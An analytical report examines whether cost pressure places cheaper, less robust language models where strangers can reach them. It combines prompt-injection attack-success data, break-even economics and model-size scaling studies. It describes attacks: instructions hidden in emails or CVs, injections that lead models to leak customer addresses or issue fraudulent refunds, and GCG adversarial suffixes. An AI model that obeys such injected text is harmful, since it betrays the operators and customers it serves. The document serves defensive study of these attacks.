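# Whether cost pressure pushes the least robust AI models into the most exposed roles

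## The claim and how it could be tested

Companies use language models, programs that read text and write text in reply, to handle messages from strangers. An online shop, for example, might have a model sort its support email. The model labels each message as a complaint, a refund request or spam, looks up the sender's customer record and drafts an answer. Most of the messages come from customers, but anyone who knows the shop's email address can send one. Someone could write near the bottom of a message that the records system has moved and that the reply should therefore include the last five customers' addresses. If the model follows that instruction, the shop leaks its customers' data even though no one has broken into its systems.

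The shop also has to choose which model to use. Developers sell several at different prices, and sorting email is easy, high-volume work, so a cheap model looks sensible. If cheap models are also the easiest to manipulate, saving money this way puts the weakest models where strangers can reach them. Some practical advice already treats weaker models as riskier in such roles. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for software that runs a personal AI agent, has the rule "Do not use older/weaker/smaller tiers for tool-enabled agents or untrusted inboxes." However, *Prompt injection at scale*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a test of sixteen leading models, reports that neither size nor price predicted which models resisted the attacks, and that twelve issued a fraudulent refund when the attacker's instruction did not interfere with the user's own task.

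### Terms

Untrusted input is text or images that reach a model from someone its operator has no reason to trust. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in a model's input to make it act against its operator or user. A direct injection comes from someone typing to the model, for instance in a support chat window. An indirect one arrives inside content the model has to process, such as the shop's email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. He explains that database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. It has no built-in separation between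 its operator's instructions and a stranger's, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people who confuse the two tend to ignore injection, because a chatbot that recites a recipe for napalm embarrasses its vendor and not them. The difference also matters for evidence, because a model may refuse every request for a weapon and still follow an injected request, which can look ordinary. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a marketing email tells an assistant to mark another message, which contains a contract deadline,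 as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing in that request would trigger a refusal in a model that has only learned to refuse dangerous topics.

Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to manipulate it. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models, divide successful attacks by all attempts. Others count success "within k attempts", meaning at least one success in k tries, which can give a much higher figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for a single attempt and 20.0% within fifteen. If the tries were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. It is lower because some scenarios are much harder to break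 than others, and repeated attempts on those tend to keep failing.

The rate also depends on the attacker. A fixed list of known attacks is a weaker test than an adaptive attack, which the attacker improves by watching how the target responds. Willison's series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025) describes how fourteen researchers used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

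A model's tier is its position in its developer's price range, such as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus at Anthropic or Luna, Terra and Sol at OpenAI. Exposure is how much untrusted input a role receives and how easily an attacker can reach it. Privilege is what the model can read or do in that role. Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", a system is open to data theft if it reads untrusted content, can see private data and can send information out. The first condition is a form of exposure and the other two are forms of privilege. The shop's email model meets all three. A model that summarises public web pages and has no other tools is highly exposed but has almost no privilege, while one that maintains a company's payroll code may have a lot of privilege but little exposure.

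### Four links

The claim has four parts: cheaper models are less robust, exposed roles tend to get cheaper models, cost is the reason they do, and this pairing leads to more actual harm. Some of these could be true while others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Experiments can test whether cheaper models are less robust. The most convincing test would compare one developer's cheap and expensive models, released at about the same time, using the same attacks and the same tools. It would be good support for the claim if attacks succeeded more often against the cheap models, even when the attackers were adaptive. Equal or lower success rates against the cheap models would count against the claim.

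Deployment is harder to observe because companies rarely announce which model processes their email. Product documentation, default settings and usage data broken down by task can help, but the records have to cover sheltered roles as well as exposed ones. For example, finding that 70% of support chats ran on cheap models would show nothing about exposure if 70% of internal document work did too. If companies followed OpenClaw's advice, the exposed roles would have the better models and this part of the claim would be wrong.

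Cost is not the only possible reason a company picks a small model. The relevant cost here is inference cost, the expense of running a trained model on one request, which developers usually price per million tokens read and written. But a company may also pick a small model because it answers faster, because it runs on the company's own machines and keeps customer data in-house, or because nobody has reviewed a choice made two years ago. Price changes can help distinguish cost from these other reasons. If a strong model becomes cheaper and companies then start using it to handle their inboxes, cost was probably what held them back. If they don't switch, the reason was probably something else. Cost pressure can also weaken a system without any change of model. An operator can reduce the model's thinking, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, to save on tokens. It can also leave out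 a safeguard, meaning a check outside the model such as a classifier that scans incoming content or blocks a risky action.

Even if all of this is true, it may not lead to harm. If the shop's model could only attach labels to messages, an attacker who took it over could only mislabel them. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* recommends building systems in which manipulation has limited effects even when some attacks succeed. David C passes on the rule that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. OpenClaw suggests using a separate reader agent without tools, which summarises untrusted content and passes only the summary to the main agent. In a design like that, a cheap model could be a reasonable choice for the exposed role.

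Among roles with similar privileges, evidence of harm would therefore be more compromises per message, or more damaging ones, where cheap models do the reading. A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence against harm, because attackers have good reason to hide a success from the user. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran generally required attackers to do so.

### A measure of concentration

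The expected number of compromises in a month can be written as

expected compromises = sum over roles of (messages × share carrying an attack × success rate)

where the success rate is that of the model in its role, with its tools and safeguards in place. The share carrying an attack is poorly known. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight per million, with a keyword search that would miss unfamiliar wording. An inbox that someone has deliberately targeted could be far worse.

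A message-weighted attack success rate can show whether vulnerability is concentrated in the busy, exposed roles. It is the average of the attack success rates for the models in each role, weighted by each role's share of all messages rather than its share of attacks. If the same models were assigned to the same roles at random, with every model equally likely to land in every role, the expected weighted rate would be the unweighted average of the models' success rates. Vulnerability is concentrated in the busy roles if the actual weighted rate is higher than that average.

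An invented example illustrates how large the effect could be. A company handles 9 million emails from outside and 1 million internal documents a month. It has a cheap model, which attackers manipulate in 3% of attempts, and a strong one, which they manipulate in 0.2%. One email in 10,000 contains an attack, and none of the internal documents do.

| Assignment (invented figures) | Message-weighted success rate | Expected compromises a month |
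|---|---|---|
| Cheap model on email, strong model on documents | (9 × 3% + 1 × 0.2%) ÷ 10 = 2.72% | 27 |
| Strong model on email, cheap model on documents | (9 × 0.2% + 1 × 3%) ÷ 10 = 0.48% | 1.8 |
| Average over a random assignment | (3% + 0.2%) ÷ 2 = 1.60% | 14.4 |

With the cheap model on email, the weighted rate is 1.12 percentage points above the random benchmark. For n roles, the gap is the sum over roles of (share of messages − 1/n) × (success rate − average success rate), which is positive when the busier roles have the weaker models. Here each role contributes 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 points. The safer assignment also sends nine times as many messages to the expensive model as the other assignment, and how much that matters depends on current prices.

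The measure treats a stranger's email and a colleague's memo as equally exposed unless the attack share is included, which is why the last column differs by a factor of fifteen and the weighted rate by less than six. It does not account for privilege, so estimating harm would also require the expected loss per compromise. It can show that weak models are paired with busy roles, but not why.

Published success rates are also hard to use directly. Dziemian and colleagues call theirs an upper bound because their attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They add that even low rates matter when an agent reads thousands of outside inputs a day. The software around the model also changes the rate. In *INFUSE*, a test of agents that work through the command line, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replayed 456 task-and-attack pairings in which the attack had succeeded,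 using the same model inside two commercial coding tools, and only 102 worked again.

### Size, price, age and training

OpenClaw's warning about "older/weaker/smaller" tiers combines several properties that often occur together: size (the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), the developer's price, age, and safety training (whatever the developer did to make the model resist manipulation). If they all vary in a comparison, we can't tell which one matters. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test of injections in compliance documents, attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. These models differ in developer, generation and training as well as size, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

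Comparisons that hold one property fixed can give quite different results. Nguyen and colleagues found a lower attack rate for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (10.4%) than for one with 32 billion (25.7%). The small model was a generation newer, so the result shows that other factors can outweigh size, not that small models are safer. On its coding test, Anthropic reports 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for its successor, Opus 5. Both models are in the same tier, so tier cannot explain the gap. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its general capability.

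Size is the hardest of the four to study in commercial models, since developers seldom publish it. Anthropic's account of how it trained Opus 5 includes data sources and a knowledge cutoff date but no parameter count. Researchers who want to vary size have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download, while tests of commercial models can compare them only by price. Price is partly a business decision, and halving it does not make a model any easier to manipulate.

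What a company can do about the problem also depends on why its cheap model is less robust. If the cause is the model's age, the company should replace it, and a newer one may cost no more. If the cause is training, developers could make their cheap models more robust. The company has to choose between paying more and giving the model less privilege only if small size itself causes the weakness.

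### Low rates that come from failure

A model that is bad at its own tasks may also be bad at the attacker's. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in copies of a forum and a software-development site. Web-browsing agents started on the attacker's task 16 to 86% of the time and completed it 0 to 17% of the time. The published abstract calls this "security by incompetence". *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) compares three coding agents and links lower attack success to the same execution errors that spoil legitimate tasks. It reports no sign that any agent was specifically rejecting malicious requests.

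A less capable model may appear more robust because it fails at many tasks, including the attacker's. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against GPT-5-Nano and 26.3% against the larger GPT-5, but GPT-5-Nano also completed only 65% of its ordinary tasks without any attack, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. The lowest attack success rate in the study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness. Attack success rates can also overstate a model's vulnerability. In a paper-reviewing task in *LongPIBench* (2026), the attacker's preferred outcome occurred 3% of the time with no injection, so success rates should be reported with a no-attack baseline.

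On balance, cheap models probably look more robust in tests than they are, because they sometimes fail to carry out an attack they didn't resist. Tests that ignore this will tend to understate the case for the claim. Incompetence would also do little to protect the shop, because the attacker there wants the model to look up some records and write an email, and the shop would not have deployed a model that couldn't do that.

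## The economic argument and what current prices imply

The hypothetical company with 9 million outside emails and 1 million internal documents a month could cut its expected monthly compromises from 27 to 1.8 by moving its strong model from documents to email. If every item is 2,000 tokens long, needs a 200-token reply, and goes to one of two current models at list price, the move raises the monthly bill from $8,700 to $54,300. The increase is about $1,800 for each compromise avoided. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much a compromise costs the company, and the company can only consider it if it knows that the two models differ in robustness.

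If the economic argument is right, many companies will keep using a cheap model for email. In a busy inbox, a small difference in price per message adds up to a large sum. Most messages are routine, so a cheap model seems to handle them well enough. Buyers can easily see prices and the quality of ordinary answers, but not robustness to attack. When an attack succeeds, customers or other third parties bear part of the loss. A company could therefore choose the cheap model even after weighing everything it knows and all the costs it would have to pay.

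### What a message costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both cost 20 times as much, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At the lower prices, reading a 2,000-token email and writing a 200-token reply costs (2,000 × $0.10 + 200 × $0.50) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0003.

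| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | 10 million such emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $60,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $120,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $240,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $300,000 |

Real bills differ from these figures. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, while the price of Sonnet 5.5 stays the same. *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026) reports that about 90% of requests to the previous Haiku were shorter than that. An email would rarely reach that length, but an attachment might. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. Reading a paper of that size and writing 200 tokens costs $0.063 on Haiku 5.5 and $0.252 on Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet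 is then only four times as expensive, but the difference is 19 cents, about 33 times the difference on a short email. OpenAI raises the prices of Luna and Sol by the same factors for long prompts, so the ratio between their prices stays at 20.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* explains that Claude 4.7 and later models use a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) that produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. This is one reason Anthropic puts the average saving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 at 75%, as Riley reports, when the list price fell by 90% for most requests. Models also differ in how many tokens they use on the same task, including any thinking tokens, which the customer pays for as output.

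Caching, which lets a customer pay less for text that the model has recently read, can matter more than either. If the shop puts a 5,000-token instruction manual in front of every email, the price difference between Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 is 1.5 cents per email without caching and 0.6 cents when the manual comes from the cache. But caching can also raise the bill, because model developers charge extra for storing text. In a test posted on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*, a user ran the same six-turn conversation on both models. Luna's list prices were then a third higher than GPT-5.4 mini's, but the conversation cost almost twice as much on Luna, mostly because about 70% of its input counted as newly stored text.

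Some charges don't depend on the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each. If the shop's model ran one search for every email, the searches would cost more than the upgrade from Haiku to Sonnet.

### Why the cheap model looks good enough

Developers recommend their cheapest models for this kind of work. *Claude Haiku 5.5*, from Anthropic, suggests the model for classification, request routing, chat and live support. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna as "designed for cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads". When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, it listed classifying customer interactions among the tasks that could become economical to run broadly (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Companies may not follow this advice, but it shows which model a buyer would pick by default after reading the documentation.

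In the same announcement, OpenAI also tells businesses to consider the stakes and the cost of error, and to run evaluations that show where a more capable model improves the result. This is sensible, but a typical evaluation would miss the problem. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 old emails and compares the two models' labels and draft replies. If one email in 100,000 contains an attack, the chance that the sample includes even one is below 10%. The shop would conclude that the cheap model works well enough, which is true for nearly all of its email.

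Published benchmarks have the same gap. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reproduces the results that Anthropic released with the model, and none of the benchmarks measures resistance to prompt injection. They cover office work, computer use, coding, difficult exam questions and chart reading. Haiku 5.5 scores 72.4% on a computer-use test, compared with 83.9% for Sonnet 5.5, and 39.2% on a hard command-line test, compared with 70.6%. A shop that only needs to tell complaints from refund requests could reasonably decide that these differences don't matter to it.

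### Robustness as a hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In its model, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. With full information, every car could be traded to the benefit of both sides. But at a price p, owners sell only cars worth less than p to them. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth ¾p to a buyer, so buyers won't pay p. Because this is true at every price, nobody trades.

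In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson used this theory to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. If customers can't tell which product is safer, they won't pay more for the safer one, and its maker can't recover the cost of making it safe.

Robustness to prompt injection is hard for a buyer to judge for a similar reason. Suppose attackers manipulate a model in 3% of attempts. A shop that tries 30 independent attacks of the same quality has a 40% chance of seeing all of them fail, and its own attacks are probably weaker than a determined attacker's. Akerlof's car owner learns the car's quality by driving it, but the shop would learn little from using the model. If one email in 100,000 carries an attack and 3% of attacks succeed, the shop would have one compromise per 3.3 million emails. At 10,000 emails a month, that is about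 one every 28 years, and the shop might not notice it.

The market for language models is better than the used-car market in some respects. Every customer of Haiku 5.5 gets the same model, so they can all learn from one public test, whereas inspecting one used car reveals little about the next. Developers charge different prices for different tiers, so they don't have to sell a weak model as a strong one. The seller's advantage in knowledge is also smaller, since a developer can't be sure how well its model will resist attacks nobody has invented yet.

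Akerlof lists institutions that reduce hidden-quality problems, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brand names should help here, because an embarrassing attack on Haiku would also hurt sales of Opus. Developers also publish some safety tests, and outsiders such as Dziemian and colleagues run attack competitions. A guarantee would be a stronger signal, because a developer that agreed to pay for losses from prompt injection would have a direct reason to prevent them.

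Testing helps less when the seller chooses the tester. Anderson compares two ways of certifying secure computer systems. Under the American "Orange Book", the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory, which gave it a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and he did not find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases are not a representative sample, but the incentive he describes also exists when a model developer designs, runs and publishes its own attack tests.

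A buyer who can't tell how robust a model is may ignore robustness and choose by price. Another, following OpenClaw's warning about smaller tiers, may pay 20 times as much for a model that is no harder to manipulate.

### Losses that fall on other people

Anderson's main example of misplaced losses is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud although they spent less on security. The countries surely differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of liability, but it suggests that liability influences how well companies spend on security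 as well as how much.

He also cites the economist Hal Varian on computers that attackers take over and use to flood other websites with traffic. People might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but not even $1 to stop that computer being used against Amazon or Microsoft.

The shop's share of a loss would depend on what the attacker did. If an injected instruction triggers a fraudulent refund, the shop bears the whole loss. If it makes the model send out five customers' addresses, the customers face the scams that may follow, while the shop might lose some business or pay compensation. When a shop buys its support service from a vendor, the vendor chooses the model but the shop loses the money, and the vendor's share of the loss depends on their contract.

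### When an upgrade pays

These considerations fit into one inequality. Let a be the share of messages that carry an attack, p the success rate against the model, L the total loss from a compromise, f the share of that loss that the deployer bears, and c the inference cost per message. Each message then costs the deployer, on average,

c + a × p × f × L

Upgrading raises c by Δc and lowers p by Δp. It pays when

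a × Δp × f × L > Δc

For the example email, Δc is $0.0060 − $0.0003 = $0.0057. If one message in 100,000 carries an attack, the upgrade lowers the attack success rate by 3 percentage points, and the deployer bears the whole loss, upgrading saves money if L is more than $0.0057 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.03) = $19,000. Over ten million emails, which would contain 100 attacks, the upgrade costs $57,000 and prevents three attacks from succeeding, or $19,000 per attack prevented.

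| Change from the example | Loss per compromise above which upgrading pays |
|---|---|
| None | $19,000 |
| One message in 10,000 carries an attack | $1,900 |
| One message in a million carries an attack | $190,000 |
| Success rate falls by 30 points | $1,900 |
| Success rate falls by 0.3 points | $190,000 |
| Deployer bears half the loss | $38,000 |
| Deployer bears a tenth of the loss | $190,000 |
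| Half-price batch processing for both models | $9,500 |
| Upgrade to Claude Fable 5.2 instead, with the same 3-point fall | $79,000 |

A $200 fraudulent refund would not justify the upgrade in any of these rows, but a leak of a large customer database might justify it in most of them. The role's privileges therefore matter as much as the model's price, because they limit how large L can be.

When f is below 1, the deployer's interest can differ from everyone else's. If the shop bears 20% of a loss, it will upgrade only if the total loss exceeds $95,000, but the upgrade is worthwhile for the shop and its customers together above $19,000. For losses between those figures, the shop saves money by not upgrading, and its customers remain exposed.

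Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, use nearly the same quantities. In their model, a firm faces an attack with probability t, the attack succeeds with probability v, and a successful attack costs the firm λ. Spending z on security lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(z, v). The net benefit is [v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z, and the firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. They define λ as the loss to the firm, so the calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

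They show that the amount a firm should spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk, which is not the same as how vulnerable the firm is. With one of the formulas they study and a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if attacks succeed less than about 10% of the time or more than about 70%. At the upper end, each dollar reduces the risk too little. The same applies to choosing a model. Cutting the attack success rate from 60% to 57% is worth as much as cutting it from 3% to zero, so even a very weak cheap model isn't worth upgrading unless the stronger one is better by a large enough margin.

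Gordon and Loeb also prove that, for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. This limit doesn't apply directly to a choice between two models, because it assumes that the firm can buy security in small amounts and that even the first dollar helps, whereas an upgrade comes as a single step. If the stronger model stopped every attack, it would be worth buying at any price up to the full expected loss.

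The break-even calculation is simplified in several ways. It assumes the deployer is indifferent to risk, although a small shop might pay extra to avoid a loss that could bankrupt it. It also assumes the share of attacks is fixed, but attackers may move on when a target becomes harder, which would make upgrading more valuable. Finally, it compares only two models. Adding a safeguard or reducing the model's privileges might prevent the same losses for less, so an upgrade that passes the break-even test isn't necessarily the best use of the money.

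A price list gives only Δc. Attack tests can estimate Δp, but a is much less certain. The example's rate of one in 100,000 is close to what Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, but the rate in a shop's inbox could easily be ten times higher or lower. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for working out the probabilities of threat and vulnerability, and Anderson and Moore's later survey of security economics lists metrics among the field's challenges. L and f vary with the role and the contract, and a company may not know either value until something goes wrong.

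Most of the argument rests on empirical premises. Deployment records could show whether companies give routine messages to cheap models. If buyers switched models after researchers published new attack results, robustness would be more visible to buyers than the argument requires. Incident and court records could show how much of the loss falls on outsiders. Higher volume clearly raises the bill, but its effect on the choice of model is less obvious.

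### Does volume matter?

If attacks make up a constant share of email, the break-even point doesn't depend on the number of messages. A shop with ten times as many messages pays ten times as much for the upgrade and prevents ten times as many compromises, so high volume gives it no additional reason to choose the cheap model.

Volume does matter if the number of attacks stays the same while legitimate email grows. Suppose a small shop receives 10,000 emails a month, a large one receives 10 million, and 100 of the emails to each are malicious. The upgrade costs the small shop $57 a month and prevents three compromises, or $19 per compromise. The large shop pays $57,000 to prevent the same number, or $19,000 per compromise. The busiest inboxes would then have the strongest reason to use a cheap model. The share of their email that is malicious would also be the lowest, so a role's message count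 may overstate its exposure.

The large shop is also likely to pay attention to $57,000 a month, whereas nobody in the small one will discuss $57. The manager who approves the model budget sees the saving every month, but the expected loss doesn't appear in any account until there is a compromise.

On the other hand, a stronger model may pay for itself without preventing any attacks. At $20 an hour, a minute of staff time costs 33 cents. For a shop whose staff review the drafts, upgrading from Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 would therefore break even if better drafts saved just one minute of work in every 58 emails. Cost pressure is probably strongest where no person reads the output, such as in bulk sorting, or where the cheaper model does ordinary work just as well.

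### Price ratios and price gaps

Headlines about prices usually give ratios, but the break-even depends on the absolute difference per message. The ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. A post on the company's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, gives the old and new prices for its GPT-5.6 models. The table applies these prices, along with earlier and later ones, to the same 2,000-token email. The last column keeps the example's other assumptions.

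| Models | Cheap model | Dearer model | Ratio | Gap | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, before July 30 | $0.0032 | $0.0160 | 5 | $0.0128 | $42,700 |
| The same, after the cut to Luna | $0.0006 | $0.0160 | 25 | $0.0154 | $51,200 |
| The same, after the August cut to Sol | $0.0006 | $0.0120 | 19 | $0.0114 | $37,900 |
| GPT-6 Luna and Sol | $0.0003 | $0.0060 | 20 | $0.0057 | $19,000 |
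| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | $0.0030 | $0.0090 | 3 | $0.0060 | $20,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | $0.0003 | $0.0060 | 20 | $0.0057 | $19,000 |

OpenAI's July cut made Luna 80% cheaper and left Sol unchanged, which widened the gap and strengthened the reason to stay with Luna. The lower prices of Sol and then GPT-6 Sol narrowed the gap and weakened that reason. Between the first OpenAI row and GPT-6, the ratio rose from 5 to 20 while the gap fell by more than half. Falling prices weaken the pressure only if the better model gets cheaper. Further cuts to the cheap models would hardly matter, since even a free Luna would widen the gap by just $0.0003.

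At Anthropic, a year of price cuts made the cheap model much cheaper and raised the ratio from 3 to 20, but the gap, which is the extra amount customers pay to upgrade, barely changed. After allowing for the new tokenizer, the gap increased. A 2,000-token input and 200-token reply on Sonnet 4.5 come to about 2,600 and 260 tokens on Sonnet 5.5, which makes the new gap about $0.0074.

The gap has narrowed considerably over a longer period, but not steadily. At the prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*, which includes older models, the example email costs about 7 cents more on GPT-4 than on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same year, 2023. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, released in 2025, is only 0.43 cents, smaller than for any pair in the table. Small models don't always get cheaper. Tech.co's *Anthropic's New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024) reported that Anthropic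 raised the price of its small model fourfold with Claude 3.5 Haiku, citing its greater intelligence.

A company may be able to choose a cheaper upgrade. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5 in its rates for ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office work and coding. At those rates, the cost gap with Luna would fall to $0.0027 per email, and the break-even loss would fall to $9,000 if Terra offered the same improvement in robustness.

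Buyers don't necessarily calculate this way. A manager who sees that one model costs 20 times as much as another may reject it without considering that 20 times a very small cost may still be small. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers lately seem much more interested in price, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models have put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. This is a reporter's impression of the whole market. It fits the view that price influences which models companies choose, but it doesn't show that price outweighs security in exposed roles.

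### What developers and contracts can change

Buyers have to take each model's robustness as given, but developers can change it. Training a model to resist manipulation is mostly a fixed cost, which the developer can spread over all its customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends an extra $5 million on robustness training for its cheap model, and the model handles 100 billion messages before it is replaced. The training would cost $0.00005 per message, less than a hundredth of the $0.0057 that a customer pays to upgrade. If training can produce most of the benefit, making the cheap model robust would cost far less than having every customer buy a better one.

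The developer still needs a reason to spend the money. If buyers can't see how robust a model is, robustness will sell few additional copies, and the developer might spend the money on benchmarks that buyers do look at. Spreading the cost also works only for training. If robustness requires a larger model or more thinking on each message, the developer pays for it on every message, and that will raise the price.

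Developers might even have a reason to keep the cheap tier weak. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it. Roofs would have cost little. A developer could in principle hold back robustness training from its cheap model to sell more of the expensive one. But Dupuit's passengers could see the missing roof, and a defect that customers can't see won't persuade them to pay for a better tier. The strategy would make sense only if developers also advertised the difference.

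Liability and contracts can change f. A law that made deployers compensate customers in full would raise f to 1, and the shop that bore 20% of its losses would then upgrade at $19,000 rather than $95,000. A business customer could achieve something similar by requiring compensation in its contract with a support vendor. A fine larger than the harm would push f above 1. The law could also make the developer liable, which would give it a reason to train its cheap models better. The developer is in a better position to do this than any single shop.

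These rules work only if someone can connect the loss to the model. A customer who receives a convincing scam call may never learn that the caller got the number from a manipulated support assistant. If victims trace one leak in five to its source, a shop that is legally liable for all the harm still expects to pay for only a fifth of it. Logs of what the model read and did would make tracing easier, but a shop that expects to be liable has little reason to keep them unless a law or contract requires it.

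## Experiments that vary model size

The break-even calculation assumed that attackers succeed less often against the more expensive model. To test whether size causes such a difference, researchers can use open-weight families, whose parameter counts are public. A developer usually releases several sizes of a model together, trained on similar data with similar methods, so researchers can run the same attack on each size and compare the results.

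### Models without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues compared two model families. Pythia is a set of ten research models that share an architecture and a public training dataset, and the largest has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Qwen2.5 is more modern, and they used versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers, which pick one of two labels instead of writing text. The tasks included telling spam from ordinary email, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched.

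The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input to flip the label. The simplest attack kept trying random strings. A stronger one, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's own weights to estimate which token replacements would push the model furthest towards the wrong label. It then tests the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise the small models' ordinary mistakes would have counted as successful attacks.

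Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models compared the lengths of two words. The larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews but not on spam, which is the task closest to sorting the shop's email.

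The one exception was the chat versions of Qwen2.5, whose robustness rose steadily with size when Howe and colleagues gave them harmful questions. Unlike the classifiers, these versions had gone through safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models benefit more from it. The comparison can't prove this because the task also changed, from choosing a label to writing an answer.

### What adversarial training adds

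Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on examples of them. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

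The larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power, because the work of training on one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would have to learn from a tenth as many examples to use the same computing power, and the larger models needed more than that. A developer therefore can't easily cite the price of computing as the reason a cheap model isn't robust. But if the examples have to come from human attackers, the small model's need for more of them could become the bigger expense.

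Larger models did have an advantage when the attack changed after training. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack strings at the end of the input, then tested them with the string placed 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string moved to the very beginning, no model resisted it reliably. Strangers who write to the shop choose their own wording and where to put it, so generalising to new attacks may matter more than the success rate on familiar ones.

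The study also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power. Let D be the computing power that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the amount the attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the relationship was roughly

A = c × D^s

where s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by a factor of only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their spending would then succeed more often than before. Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour, so a large enough model might eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

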